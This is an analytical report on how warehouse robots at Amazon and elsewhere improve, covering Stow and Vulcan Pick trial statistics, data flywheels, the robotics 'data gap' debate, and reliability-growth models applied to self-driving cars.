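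Redesign also pays only when a site repeats the same task many times. Over the first year, a $1 million refit of a warehouse that picks 200,000 items a day, 250 days a year, costs two cents per item, while a $5,000 refit of a home where a robot does ten chores a day costs $1.37 per chore. Residents would also have to keep their belongings in fixed places and stay out of the robot's way, which defeats much of the purpose of having help at home.

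Construction sites have enough work to justify redesigning them for robots, but they change too often. Walls go up, materials move and crews come and go, so markers and routes that work one week may be useless the next. Some outdoor work allows a weaker form of redesign. Robotaxi companies, for example, limit their cars to areas they have mapped.

Each new task needs new design work too, even when the robot stays the same. Unloading takes up more than 10% of the labor in DHL's contract logistics division. Picking boxes from warehouse shelves to fill orders takes up 15%, so DHL wants Stretch to do that next. In a trailer, a worker parks the robot and its arm unloads the boxes. To pick orders, the robot must drive through aisles, find the right product and stack boxes on a pallet without putting laundry detergent on top of potato chips. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch case pick brochure* (2026) describes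 barcode scanning, live maps and a connection to the warehouse's software, none of which the robot needs to empty a trailer.

Some of the earlier work does carry over. Kiva also used its existing shelf-carrying robots to move cartons between stations, so a Staples warehouse near Denver did not need a conveyor for the cartons. But the robots were still moving loads across a prepared floor, and a person at the station still had to pick the right item out of the bin.

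## Picking and stowing single items in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon has worked for more than a decade to automate the two jobs that Kiva's robots left to people, putting items into bins and taking them out. Its engineers have published detailed results, including failures, making this the best-documented case of robots handling varied goods in a working warehouse.

The bins are a large part of the difficulty. Amazon's fabric pods are about 2.5 meters tall, and a typical bin holds two to eight items. Amazon mixes products in the same bin to save space and make it quicker to reach a copy of any one product. Elastic bands across the front keep items from falling out while a mobile robot carries the pod, and a raised lip runs along the bottom. People can push a band aside with one hand and reach in with the other. A robot has to see through the bands, move them and work in a narrow, crowded space.

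### The contests of 2015 to 2017

From 2015 to 2017 Amazon held competitions for robots that could pick varied items out of a container and stow them on shelves or in other containers. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes the picking task from the last competition. Each robot had 15 minutes to move ten items from a container of 32 into three cardboard boxes. Half of the 32 came from a set of 40 products the teams had received in advance. The teams saw the other half only 45 minutes before their run, so their software had very little time to learn what they looked like.

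The winner, a low-cost machine called Cartman, succeeded in 72% of its grasps and took 30 seconds for each attempt. At that rate it would make about 86 successful grasps an hour. A decade earlier, people in Kiva's warehouses had been picking 500 or more order lines an hour. Several teams gave their robots both a suction cup and fingers, because neither could reliably hold every kind of item.

### How the Stow robot fills a shelf

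Amazon's Stow robot does the stowing half of the job in a working warehouse. Hudson and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A person takes items out of plastic totes and lays the eligible ones on a conveyor. One person can feed three robots.
2. The items wait beside the robot in a wall of 32 slots. The more varied they are, the better the chance that one of them fits a given gap.
3. When a pod arrives, four pairs of cameras photograph it. Neural networks estimate the outline and depth of each item as if the elastic bands were not there.
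4. Software estimates how much free space each bin has, and how much more the robot could make by pushing the contents together.
5. A matching program chooses an item, a bin and a method. It begins with items that fit into an existing gap, and puts the largest possible item into the smallest gap that leaves a safety margin. Only then does it plan stows that need extra room.
6. A small arm presses a foam disk onto the item and turns it, usually so that the item will go into the bin lengthwise. The conveyor then feeds the item between the two paddles of the gripper, which have small conveyor belts of their own.
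7. A separate machine slides a hook under the elastic bands and pulls them aside, which takes less than three seconds.
8. If the bin needs more room, the robot pushes a thin aluminum plank in beside the wall and sweeps the contents to one side. Sensors measure how much space this has made.
9. The belts in the paddles push the item into the gap. If it jams, they run backward and the item goes back to the wall of slots.

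The robot stows eight items on average before the pod leaves, and the next pod takes about six seconds to move into place.

Much of this design avoids difficult manipulation. A conveyor rolls each item into the gripper, so the robot does not have to pick anything up. People often slide a new item in against the old ones, but the robot's plank keeps them apart, which prevents a good deal of damage. Amazon says the tool "resembles a ruler stuck onto a hair straightener". Separate machines also save time, since one can open the bands while another fetches the item. People are still faster at rearranging the items in a bin, but the robot makes up most of the difference by doing several steps at once.

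### 100,000 checked attempts

The robot had made more than 500,000 stows when Hudson and colleagues published their results. Their 86% success rate comes from the latest 100,000 attempts, for which human observers checked every outcome. The table breaks these attempts down by method and lists an attempt as unproductive if the robot kept the item to try again.

| Outcome | All attempts | Inserts into free space | Sweeps |
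|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 85.86% | 90.72% | 66.67% |
| Unproductive | 9.31% | 5.68% | 23.66% |
| Defect | 4.83% | 3.60% | 9.68% |
| Time for a successful attempt | – | 10.9 seconds | 13.7 seconds |

Sweeps made up a fifth of the attempts but caused 40% of the defects and half of the unproductive attempts. To insert an item directly, the robot only has to locate a gap and aim for it. Most failures of direct insertion come from calibration errors, or from soft items whose shape and position in the gripper are uncertain. To sweep, the robot must also insert the plank beside the wall, move items of uncertain weight and stiffness, and clear as much room as the software predicted. Long, rigid items may not move at all, and soft ones can fold around the plank so that the robot cannot feel where the wall is.

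The predictions are rough. Estimates from the cameras alone were 36 mm too low on average, with a standard deviation of 40 mm. Using touch measurements from an earlier sweep of the same bin removed almost all of the bias, but the standard deviation was still 34 mm, more than the thickness of many books.

Part of the gap between inserts and sweeps arises because the matching program plans direct inserts first, which leaves the fuller bins for sweeps. Judging by the table, giving up sweeps would lower the defect rate only from 4.8% to 3.6%, and pods would go back into storage with usable space in them.

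Speed is less of a problem. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. In a separate test, a model trained to predict which attempts would succeed raised the robot's rate by about 7%, enough to close nearly all of that gap. People were quick with small items and slower when they had to crouch or use a step ladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, people would stow 4.5% faster overall without needing ladders.

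### What a 5% defect rate means at Amazon's scale

Amazon's workers stow items more than 14 billion times a year. If robots took over their target share of 80%, they would make 11.2 billion attempts a year. At the measured defect rate, they would cause about 540 million defects a year, or 1.5 million a day. Most of these defects would leave items on the floor, but about 27 million would involve damaged goods. Hudson and colleagues write that damage must be very rare for the system to be commercially viable, and that expanding it further will take "a disproportionate focus on reducing defects".

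Fixing defects also uses up some of the labor that the robots save. At the measured speeds, a person spends about 15 seconds per item when stowing by hand and a little over five when feeding three robots, so the robots save about nine and a half seconds of work per item. But they caused one defect for every 18 items they stowed successfully. If a person needed nearly three minutes to fix each defect, the robots would save no labor. This comparison somewhat overstates the labor lost to defects, because people drop and damage items too.

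No single fix would prevent most defects. The leading cause of dropped items was an elastic band that the hook had not pulled fully clear, which could fling an item back out of the bin. This accounted for only 19% of drops, so eliminating it would lower the overall defect rate from 4.8% to about 4.1%. In another case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent downward and slid to the floor, and the robot's sensors could not detect the problem.

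Damage had a similar mix of causes. More than a quarter happened when items hit the floor. Another 14% was to books on the way in, for instance when their pages caught on a neighboring item and folded back. A further 10% happened when the gripper crushed light boxes, because it squeezed everything with the same force. Engineers can probably prevent the crushing by reducing the force for light items, but books may need their own safety margins or movements. Roboticists call a set of individually rare problems like these a long tail.

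### Vulcan Pick's six-month trial

Amazon uses the name Vulcan for both its stowing robot and a separate robot, Vulcan Pick, which takes items out of the same kind of pod. The stowing robot can choose from 32 items and dozens of bins, but Vulcan Pick has to find a particular item in a particular bin and pull it out sideways. When a robot lifts an item from above, gravity holds the neighboring items down, but when it pulls an item off a shelf, friction can drag the neighbors out too.

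Software first filters out unsuitable requests, using photographs that imaging towers already take to track stock. A request goes to the robot only if the software recognizes the item and detects nothing blocking it. The item must also have a surface that a suction cup can grip, and there must be room to lift it over the lip and past the pod's metal frame.

At the station, one arm hooks the bands open. Another photographs the bin, identifies the item by comparing it with reference pictures, and evaluates about a thousand possible grips per object. It pulls the item out with its suction cup and drops it onto a conveyor just below the bin. The engineers added the conveyor because items kept falling to the floor as they came off the shelf. It also saved time, since the arm no longer had to carry each item to a drop-off point.

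The trial began in October 2024 with a single station in an active warehouse. It ran for about six hours a day on weekdays, and the robot had processed more than 12,000 requests by the end of March 2025. Park and colleagues give detailed figures for the last three months:

| Stage reached | Requests | Share of those assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the robot | 6,561 | 100% |
| Bands opened | 6,403 | 97.6% |
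| Extraction attempted | 5,157 | 78.6% |
| Item extracted without a defect | 4,690 | 71.5% |

The robot succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts but completed only 71.5% of the requests it received. Most of the difference comes from 1,246 requests in which it opened the bands and then found no safe way to continue. Usually it could not find a grip that avoided a collision, or the item was under or behind another one. Declining a request is better than dropping the item, but it means a mobile robot must take the pod to a station with a human picker, which can add to congestion on the floor.

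Even the 71.5% leaves out the requests that the filter had sent to people. Vulcan Pick's engineers present it as a system for up to 80% of customer requests, but the trial probably fell well short of that. Without the filter, the robot had found no workable plan for more than 60% of requests, so it could attempt fewer than 40%. If it had succeeded in 91% of those attempts, it would have completed at most 36% of all customer requests. The filter cannot raise that share, because it only removes requests. Better planning software may have raised it, since the engineers kept improving the robot during the trial.

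About two thirds of the failed attempts were missed picks, in which the item stayed in the bin. In another quarter, the robot pulled out more than one item. It rarely took the wrong product, though it could confuse black earbuds with white ones in the same packaging. It damaged items in only seven cases. Excluding missed picks, about 3% of attempts ended in a defect. That is lower than the Stow robot's rate, but Vulcan Pick could reject any request that looked risky.

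The trial provides little evidence about productivity because the station received only about 17 requests an hour, based on the reported hours. The station was still a pilot, although Epoch AI rates warehouse picking as in production, partly because of Vulcan.

### How much changed between 2017 and 2025

The best contest robot failed in 28% of its grasps in 2017, and Vulcan Pick failed in 9% of its attempts in early 2025. If these were two points on one trend, the failure rate would have fallen by about 14% a year, halving roughly every five years. At that rate, it would reach 1% around 2040.

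However, the robots were doing different jobs. Cartman had to handle 32 items in an open container, half of them familiar, during a 15-minute run. Vulcan Pick works with an inventory of millions of products, has to reach past the bands and lips on storage bins, and ran for months. Its success rate also covers more than grasping, because an attempt counts as a failure if the robot takes the wrong item, pulls out a neighboring one or breaks something. These differences suggest that the improvement was larger than the figures show.

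Other differences favor Vulcan Pick. The filter gives it the easier requests, and it can decline any that still look too hard, while a contest robot had a fixed list of items to pick. Vulcan Pick can also make several tries within what is counted as one attempt. Without these retries, it would have failed 14% of the time, which is half of Cartman's failure rate rather than a third.

If declined requests also count as failures, Vulcan Pick's failure rate is 28.5%, slightly worse than Cartman's. The same trial can therefore support a halving of the failure rate every five years, a halving in about seven and a half years, or no improvement. The safest conclusion is that robots can now do a much harder job about as reliably as the best contest robot did an easier one. The five-year halving is too uncertain to support a forecast for 2040.

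### From a trial to the whole fleet

In November 2025, a year after the picking trial began, Vulcan was working in only a couple of facilities and handled only the top and bottom shelves of the pods while people did the rest, according to Fortune (2025). People need ladders to reach the top shelves, so robots can make the job safer without taking it over completely.

In October 2026, Amazon's Scott Dresser told Ars Technica that the company had more than a million robots but only several thousand arms that handle products or packages, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). On those figures, such arms make up less than 1% of the fleet. Many of them don't handle loose products. BTW Media notes that the Robin arm moves packages from a pile onto mobile robots and Cardinal sorts heavier parcels. Sparrow does handle single products, but it picks them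 from open containers, which have no elastic bands to push aside.

Amazon forecast on its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026 that the number of arms would more than double during the year, 虎嗅网 reports. Dresser expects Vulcan to come into wider use in 2027, ten years after the last contest.

Working 20 hours a day at 224 items an hour, about 6,800 Stow robots could put away 80% of the items that Amazon's workers stow each year. Amazon already has several thousand robotic arms of other kinds, so it evidently knows how to install and maintain them in such numbers. At least for stowing, the defect rate looks like a more serious obstacle than the number of robots needed.

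Amazon has also abandoned a robot soon after announcing it. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on October 22, 2025, presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms. According to a note at the top of the announcement, dated February 25, 2026, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, although the underlying technology will continue to support employees. The note gives no reason, so Amazon may have stopped using it because of cost or a change of plan, not because of the robot's abilities. Enos's history of refining left out abandoned projects of this kind, but measuring progress by counting Amazon's announcements would have included Blue Jay.

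### Many fixes or one advance

Amazon's record so far fits the incremental view better. Park and colleagues describe repeatedly finding the most common type of failure, changing the robot to deal with it, and moving on to the next. One of the most valuable changes let the robot track every item in the bin ten times a second and correct its movements. This raised the success rate from 86% to 91%, cutting failures by about a third. At the rate suggested by the contest comparison, that gain equals nearly three years of progress, which is a lot for one feature but well short of ten years.

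The two Vulcan robots also show how little can carry over between similar tasks. Both work on the same pods, and both have to open elastic bands and move around crowded bins. Yet Amazon built a different gripper, band opener and motion-planning software for each. As the incremental view would predict, a robot that could stow could not automatically pick.

Some of the small fixes depended on larger advances in computer vision, much as improvements in oil refining depended on the original invention. This gives the breakthrough view some support. Vulcan Pick tracks items with Cutie, a general-purpose network for following objects in video that researchers outside the project published in 2024. An older method had lost track of items when they turned and exposed a new side. The eligibility filter uses another general-purpose network, which the engineers adapted to Amazon's bins, to estimate depth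 from ordinary photographs. The trial cannot show how far the engineers would have got without these advances in computer vision.

Park and colleagues also expect their loop to become less efficient. As they fix the common failures, the remaining ones are rarer and more specialized, and each needs its own solution. They have therefore begun experimenting with networks that turn camera images directly into movements and learn from simulated examples. In early tests on real robots, these did about as well as the hand-designed movements and could recover from some near-failures when picking an item from the bottom of a stack. However, the networks' failures are harder to diagnose and fix. Engineers can often repair a simple bug in ordinary software directly, but they have to retrain a network and make sure it does not get worse at anything else.

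A learned controller that only matches the existing software is not yet a breakthrough. Failures fall by roughly 14% a year, so a controller that cut them from 9% to about 1.8% within one year would be ten years ahead of the trend. It would have to handle the same mix of items and decline no more requests. The case for a breakthrough would be stronger if the same network could also stow, because Amazon would no longer need to engineer each task separately.

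## Learning from the records of working robots

Vulcan Pick's engineers studied its failures and fixed the most common ones by hand. But a robot in daily use also leaves a record of what it tried and whether it worked, and a machine-learning model can learn from that record directly. Roboticists call the resulting loop a data flywheel:

1. Engineers use ordinary programming to build a robot that is good enough to do useful work.
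2. The robot logs each attempt, with camera images, the action it chose and the outcome.
3. A model learns from the log to predict which actions will succeed.
4. The robot uses these predictions to choose better actions.
5. Because the robot now does more for the money, customers buy more of them, and the log grows faster.

If the loop works, each small improvement helps produce the data for the next, and progress could speed up without a breakthrough. Amazon has documented the first four steps well. The fifth is harder to show, because companies buy robots for many reasons.

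### How Robin chooses a package

Amazon's Robin arm lifts packages out of a jumbled pile on a conveyor and sets them on mobile robots one at a time. Its gripper has eight suction cups that switch on separately. The arm can pick from a pile in many ways, each with its own contact point, angle and set of cups. Checking that the arm can reach a pick without hitting anything takes time, so the software ranks the possible picks and the arm carries out the first one that passes.

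Engineers originally wrote the ranking rules by hand. Robin took packages that nothing else covered, started with the highest, and aimed near the center with as many cups as possible. These rules work for ordinary piles but not for unusual ones, where the highest package may be tall and unstable. Writing a rule for every exception soon becomes unmanageable.

Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, describe a model that learned to rank picks from more than 394,000 past attempts at hundreds of Robin stations. It consists of decision trees, which are much simpler than a large neural network. It estimates the chance of success from features such as how flat the package is, how well the cups line up with its surface, and how many of them touch it. Amazon compared several methods on its working fleet, with about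 1.16 million picks for each:

| Ranking method | Success, picks near the center | Success, picks anywhere on the package |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 92.28% | 90.57% |
| Learned model | 93.73% | 93.10% |

For picks near the center, the model cut the failure rate from 7.72% to 6.27%, a 19% reduction. The fleet handled up to five million packages a day, so the same improvement would avoid about 72,000 failures on a busy day. In a smaller test with a different mix of picks, the model reduced failures by 24%.

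The success rates were 95% and 96% in the smaller test, while Li and colleagues report 98% for more than 200 million picks in production. The conditions or the way of counting probably differed, so it is only safe to compare methods within the same test.

Amazon next set out to improve the candidate picks as well as their ranking. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to shift or rotate each candidate toward a better grip. They needed only 1,000 real picks because they made slightly altered copies of each and scored them with the success model Amazon had already trained.

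They tested the method at stations that resemble Robin's, using a million picks with it and a million without. Missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, a drop of about 19%. However, the share of picks that lifted more than one package rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%. Together, the two kinds of failure fell by 12%. The success model had been trained only to predict missed picks, so its predictions didn't account for the risk of lifting more than one package.

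Judging by the picking contests, failures fall by roughly 14% a year. At that rate, each of these 19% reductions is worth about 1.4 years of progress. Both are useful incremental improvements, though the second had not yet been shown to work in production.

### Stow's randomized test

Amazon's Stow robot originally ranked its options by each stowing method's overall success rate. A newer model uses the particular item and bin to predict the chance of success and how long a success or a failure would take. The robot then chooses the stow that should raise its hourly rate the most. It takes more risks when the pods are nearly full, because safe options are scarce.

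Hudson and colleagues tested the model at one station by assigning each arriving pod at random to the old method or the new one. The robot stowed 307.6 items an hour on 695 pods with the old method, and 326 an hour on 227 pods with the new one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). It is a 6% gain, although Hudson and colleagues report about 7% in the text of their paper. A 6% gain would have closed about 70% of the robots' speed gap with people in March 2025.

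The published comparison covers speed but not defects, which are the bigger obstacle to using Stow more widely. A robot that takes more risks could stow faster but drop more items, so a test of the model's commercial value would need to measure both speed and defects.

### What the log leaves out

A robot's log covers only the actions it took under its old rules. If Robin always aims for the center of a package, its log contains no picks near the edge. A model trained on that log can't reliably predict whether an edge pick will work, but the robot needs that prediction when something blocks the center. The robot therefore has to try some actions that it wouldn't take under its current rules, which researchers call exploration.

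Li and colleagues replaced about 41,000 of Robin's training picks with picks at roughly random points on the package. They then measured how often the model scored a successful pick higher than a failed one, which would be 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking. This rate rose from 80.2% to 84.8% on randomly placed picks but barely changed on picks near the center.

Exploration causes extra failures. With the hand-written rules, random placement caused about 1.7 more failures per hundred picks, so 41,000 such picks would mean at least 700 extra failures. That is a small number for a fleet that can prevent tens of thousands of failures a day.

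Stow has the same problem. Its rules favor tight fits, so nearly all its data came from stows close to the safety margin. To learn about other choices, the robot relaxes its margins or picks a method at random up to 5% of the time, though a failed experiment can drop an item on the floor.

The log must also record the outcome correctly. Robin's cameras check whether each package reached the mobile robot, and Stow's software can detect when an item has fallen or gone back for another try. Damage is harder to detect automatically, and Amazon relied on human observers in the 100,000 checked attempts. Some outcomes take almost no effort to label. For example, a model trained on Stow's touch measurements predicted the available space with a typical error of 2.5 cm, compared with 4 cm for the existing software, though Amazon had tested it only on recorded data.

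### Why more data helps less and less

In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) studied a similar Amazon robot that picks loose products from piles using several suction cups. They trained a neural network first on 343,000 sets of warehouse images and then on about 275,000 picks with known outcomes. It scored 90.6% on the ranking measure described above, about four points better than decision trees. Two years earlier, the Robin team's image network had done far worse than decision trees. Better vision networks had made the same kind of log more useful. The comparison used past picks, so it does not show how many failures the network would prevent on a working robot.

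The researchers also varied the number of warehouse images in the first stage. Without any, the network scored 84.4%. The first 3,400 images raised the score by 3.5 points to 87.9%, which was more than half of the total gain. Doubling the number from 172,000 to 343,000 added only 0.2 points.

Progress also slows because a robot has fewer failures to learn from as it improves. Robin's training set contained about 60,000 failures. At a 2% failure rate, a fleet making five million picks a day produces that many in less than a day. At 0.02%, it would take two months. A more reliable robot therefore needs a much larger fleet to keep learning at the same pace. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that Robin's very large fleet had handled more than two billion packages.

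This kind of learning may not fix some failures. Many of the Robin model's wrong predictions involved worn or broken suction cups, which its data did not describe. The team suggested using the model to spot faulty equipment, but someone would still have to replace the cup. Data also goes out of date. Hudson and colleagues had to keep collecting new data for Stow's model because the robot's behavior changed during development.

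### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Amazon's models each learned one job, but Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the same loop could eventually lead to general-purpose robots. He made the argument in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*.

He starts with the amount of data behind chatbots. He told UC Berkeley News that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, according to The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, writes that the biggest models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, which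 would take 114,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without breaks.

The largest comparable robot dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, and collecting it had taken a little under a year. At that pace, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up. He considers four ways to go faster:

- In teleoperation, people steer robots through a task again and again. Eight hours of work with one robot produces at most eight hours of data.
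- Simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips. It is unreliable for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimeter in modeling contact can decide whether a robot holds a glass or drops it.
- YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but it is very hard to recover exact finger movements in three dimensions from a flat picture.
- Robots doing paid work can collect data all day while customers cover the cost.

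Goldberg favors the last of these. He argues that nobody will pay for a robot that does not work, so companies should start with "good old-fashioned engineering". By this he means separate modules, based on geometry and physics, that engineers can test and repair one by one. Companies can then add learned components where these help. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, which makes machines that sort and stack packages.

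Ambi collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, or about one package for every seven seconds of data. The machines run without a remote operator, but they drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps.

Goldberg has a financial interest in this argument. He co-founded Ambi and is its chief scientist, according to the notice for his New York University talk, *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). Amazon's independent record supports part of his case. Robin and Stow both began with hand-written rules that worked well enough to produce training data. This shows that engineering can start the loop, but not that it is the only way.

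The 100,000-year forecast now looks far too long, because it assumed that companies would keep collecting data at the same rate. Generalist AI, a company that builds robot models, trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of real-world data. That is about 57 years of data, so the shortfall is now about 1,750-fold instead of 100,000-fold. If the largest dataset doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about 11 years.

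Some of the new data comes from people instead of working robots. NVIDIA has collected a million hours of people doing tasks, with video from their viewpoint and tracking of their heads and hands. O'Shei (2026) notes in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that such recordings lack the force and touch data a robot's gripper would provide. Working robots can supply some of what is missing, including records of their own failures.

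Hours may also be the wrong unit. In 虎嗅网's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), Peng Pai, co-founder of the Chinese robotics company 酷哇科技, says a robot could drive 100 km along an empty road at midday and learn almost nothing, while encountering a single plastic bag outside a busy market might reveal that its sensors give conflicting readings of soft obstacles. By this reasoning, most of Ambi's 22 years may be nearly useless for training, and a few dropped packages may matter a great deal. This also makes the data gap hard to measure, since a year of varied reading and a year of sorting parcels contain very different amounts of new information.

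### Will data solve robotics?

In May 2025, Goldberg moderated a debate at a large robotics conference in Atlanta on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues published the arguments in Science Robotics as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (2025), and MIT CSAIL summarizes them in *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for using data. Rus said that physics provides clean models for controlled settings, but that the models' assumptions fail elsewhere. For example, nobody can write equations that cover folding a family's laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program.

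Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real-world data is scarce and the variety of tasks is unlimited. Kaelbling worried about safety and warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favored combining mathematical models with learning from data. He had seen robots trained only on raw data struggle with unusual cases that a model with some physics built in could predict.

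The two sides disagree less than the motion suggests. Goldberg accepts that learned systems will eventually outperform hand-engineered ones, and Tedrake thinks robots will probably need both data and models. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* also predicts that data will solve robotics "eventually". It attributes much of the recent progress to cheap collection tools, such as a four-armed robot kit that costs about as much as a single research arm once did. Such tools let a company gather varied data before it has a product to sell, which weakens Goldberg's case for starting with a narrow job.

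Goldberg and Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, disagree more sharply about timing. Goldberg said in 2025 that humanoids would not become surgeons or household butlers within ten years. Levine told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his median estimate for robots that can run a household on their own was 2030. He also expects a flywheel, but thinks it will start with general-purpose robots. Both men have companies whose strategies depend on their views being right.

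### Does data from one job help with another?

Goldberg's route to general-purpose robots depends on data from one job making the next one easier. Otherwise, a company would have to start a separate data flywheel from nothing for each task. His example is Ambi's move from sorting packages to stacking them. He calls the two skills very different, but does not say how much data or engineering work Ambi saved on stacking by already having a sorting robot.

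Wang and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained networks to predict whether package picks would succeed, and varied the data on which the vision part of the network was pretrained. In some versions they then froze that part, so it could not adapt to packages. Decision trees scored 86.5%.

| What the vision network learned from first | Frozen afterward? | Score on packages |
|---|---|---|
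| Nothing | No | 84.5% |
| Ordinary photographs | Yes | 87.0% |
| Images of loose products | Yes | 85.4% |
| Images of loose products | No | 87.4% |
| Images of packages | No | 88.3% |

Images of loose products, from Amazon's other picking job, helped with packages about three quarters as much as package images did, as long as the vision network could keep adapting. But when the researchers froze the network, ordinary photographs worked better than the images of loose products. The variety in everyday photographs may have helped more with recognizing a good grip than the similarity of the task did.

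This was also an easy case for transfer, because both jobs involve looking down at a pile and choosing where to place suction cups, and every version of the network still learned from 100,000 labeled package picks. The robot had to judge picks but did not have to learn a new movement. Moving from parcels to laundry would be a much larger step. Epoch AI found that developers rarely demonstrate transfer and advises against assuming it.

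Amazon's data is therefore much better evidence for a flywheel within one job than for one that carries over to other jobs. Results from Tedrake's apple-slicing robot suggest that transfer between jobs may depend on collecting data from many tasks together. If so, 22 years of parcel-sorting data could be a poor start toward a general-purpose robot, even though it improves parcel sorting. Ambi could help settle this by training one stacking robot with its sorting data and another without, then publishing how many practice stacks each needed to reach the same defect rate.

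## Removing rare failures: reliability and the record of self-driving cars

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. Each extra nine cuts failures tenfold, but tends to take much longer to reach than the last, because engineers can only repair faults they have seen and rarer faults take longer to appear.

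Suppose a new robot has ten common faults, each of which spoils one task in 1,000, and 1,000 rare faults, each of which spoils one task in 100,000. Each group spoils about 1% of tasks, so the robot fails about 2% of the time. Engineers permanently repair every fault the first time it occurs. After 5,000 tasks they have probably fixed all ten common faults but only about 50 of the rare ones, and the failure rate is just under 1%. Halving it again takes nearly 70,000 more tasks.

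Self-driving cars have one of the longest public records of work to remove rare failures. Companies have been doing this work for more than 15 years, and regulators require them to report many of the failures that remain.

### How reliability grows with experience

In 1962 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, published the failure records of several systems under development. As ReliaSoft's *Duane Model* explains, he plotted the average time between failures against total operating time, with both on logarithmic scales, and the points followed a straight line. This means that one quantity rises as a fixed power of the other:

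average time between failures = K × (total operating time)^α

K reflects the system's initial reliability, and the exponent α reflects how strongly it improves with experience. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives typical industrial values of 0.3 to 0.6 for α. In the 1970s Larry Crow, a US Army statistician, turned Duane's line into a probability model in which failures occur at random, but at a rate that falls as operating time builds up. This lets engineers attach margins of error to their forecasts.

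In one of NIST's examples, a system failed eight times in a 1,500-hour test, or once every 187 hours on average. The first four failures came within 347 hours, and the other four took another 1,150. Because the average includes the early hours, when failures were more frequent, it understates how reliable the system was by the end. The fitted exponent was 0.437, and dividing 187 by 1 − 0.437 gives about 333 hours between failures at that point.

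With an exponent of 0.4, making failures ten times rarer takes 10^(1/0.4), or about 316 times the experience. How many years that takes depends on how quickly the fleet grows. If cumulative operation doubles every year, it takes 8.3 years. If a fleet built up its experience in one year and then stays the same size, it takes another 315. The exponent matters a great deal too:

| Exponent | Experience needed for a tenfold cut in failures | Years, if experience doubles yearly |
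|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,154 times | 11.1 |
| 0.4 | 316 times | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 46 times | 5.5 |

SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, points out that under Duane's model reliability grows quickly at first and slowly later, which logarithmic paper tends to hide. The straight line can therefore give a false impression of steady progress.

Duane's law describes what tends to happen when engineers repeatedly test a system, analyze its failures and fix them, a process that the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) calls "test, analyze, and fix". The trend may not continue if a repair does not work or the robot takes on a harder job.

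The law also gives a baseline for judging breakthroughs. If the exponent is 0.4 and experience doubles every year, failures fall by 24% a year. To put a robot ten years ahead of that trend within a single year, a new method would have to cut failures about twentyfold.

### Long tasks and the burden of proof

Small failure rates add up when a task has many steps. If a robot must complete 20 steps in a row and any failure ruins the task, its chance of finishing is the success rate for one step multiplied by itself 20 times:

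| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99.95% | 99% |

A robot that now succeeds at 99% of steps would therefore have to fail one-twentieth as often to finish 99% of such tasks. With an exponent of 0.4, that takes about 1,800 times as much experience. The calculation overstates the experience needed by robots that can notice a mistake and try again, as Vulcan Pick often does, because only the mistakes they can't undo should count.

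It also takes a lot of testing to prove that failures are rare. Under statisticians' rule of three, a robot that completes n attempts without failing has a true failure rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence. The number is three because a robot with a failure rate of p has a chance of about e^(−pn) of completing n attempts without failing, and this chance drops to 5% when pn reaches 3.

Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes 3,000 attempts without a failure. A robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of passing this test, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. So a robot has to be much more reliable than the standard requires before its maker can expect it to pass.

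Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever engineers change the software. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) proposes a way to reduce retesting by combining new tests with a statistical model of a company's earlier record. Its example uses two years of Waymo's road tests. The reduction is justified only if the earlier record is a good guide to the new software.

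### From the autobahn to half a million rides a week

In 1987 a van from Ernst Dickmanns's team at the Bundeswehr University Munich steered itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at up to 96 km/h, using cameras to follow the road. In 1995 one of the team's cars drove from Munich to Denmark and back in ordinary traffic, covering about 95% of the distance by itself.

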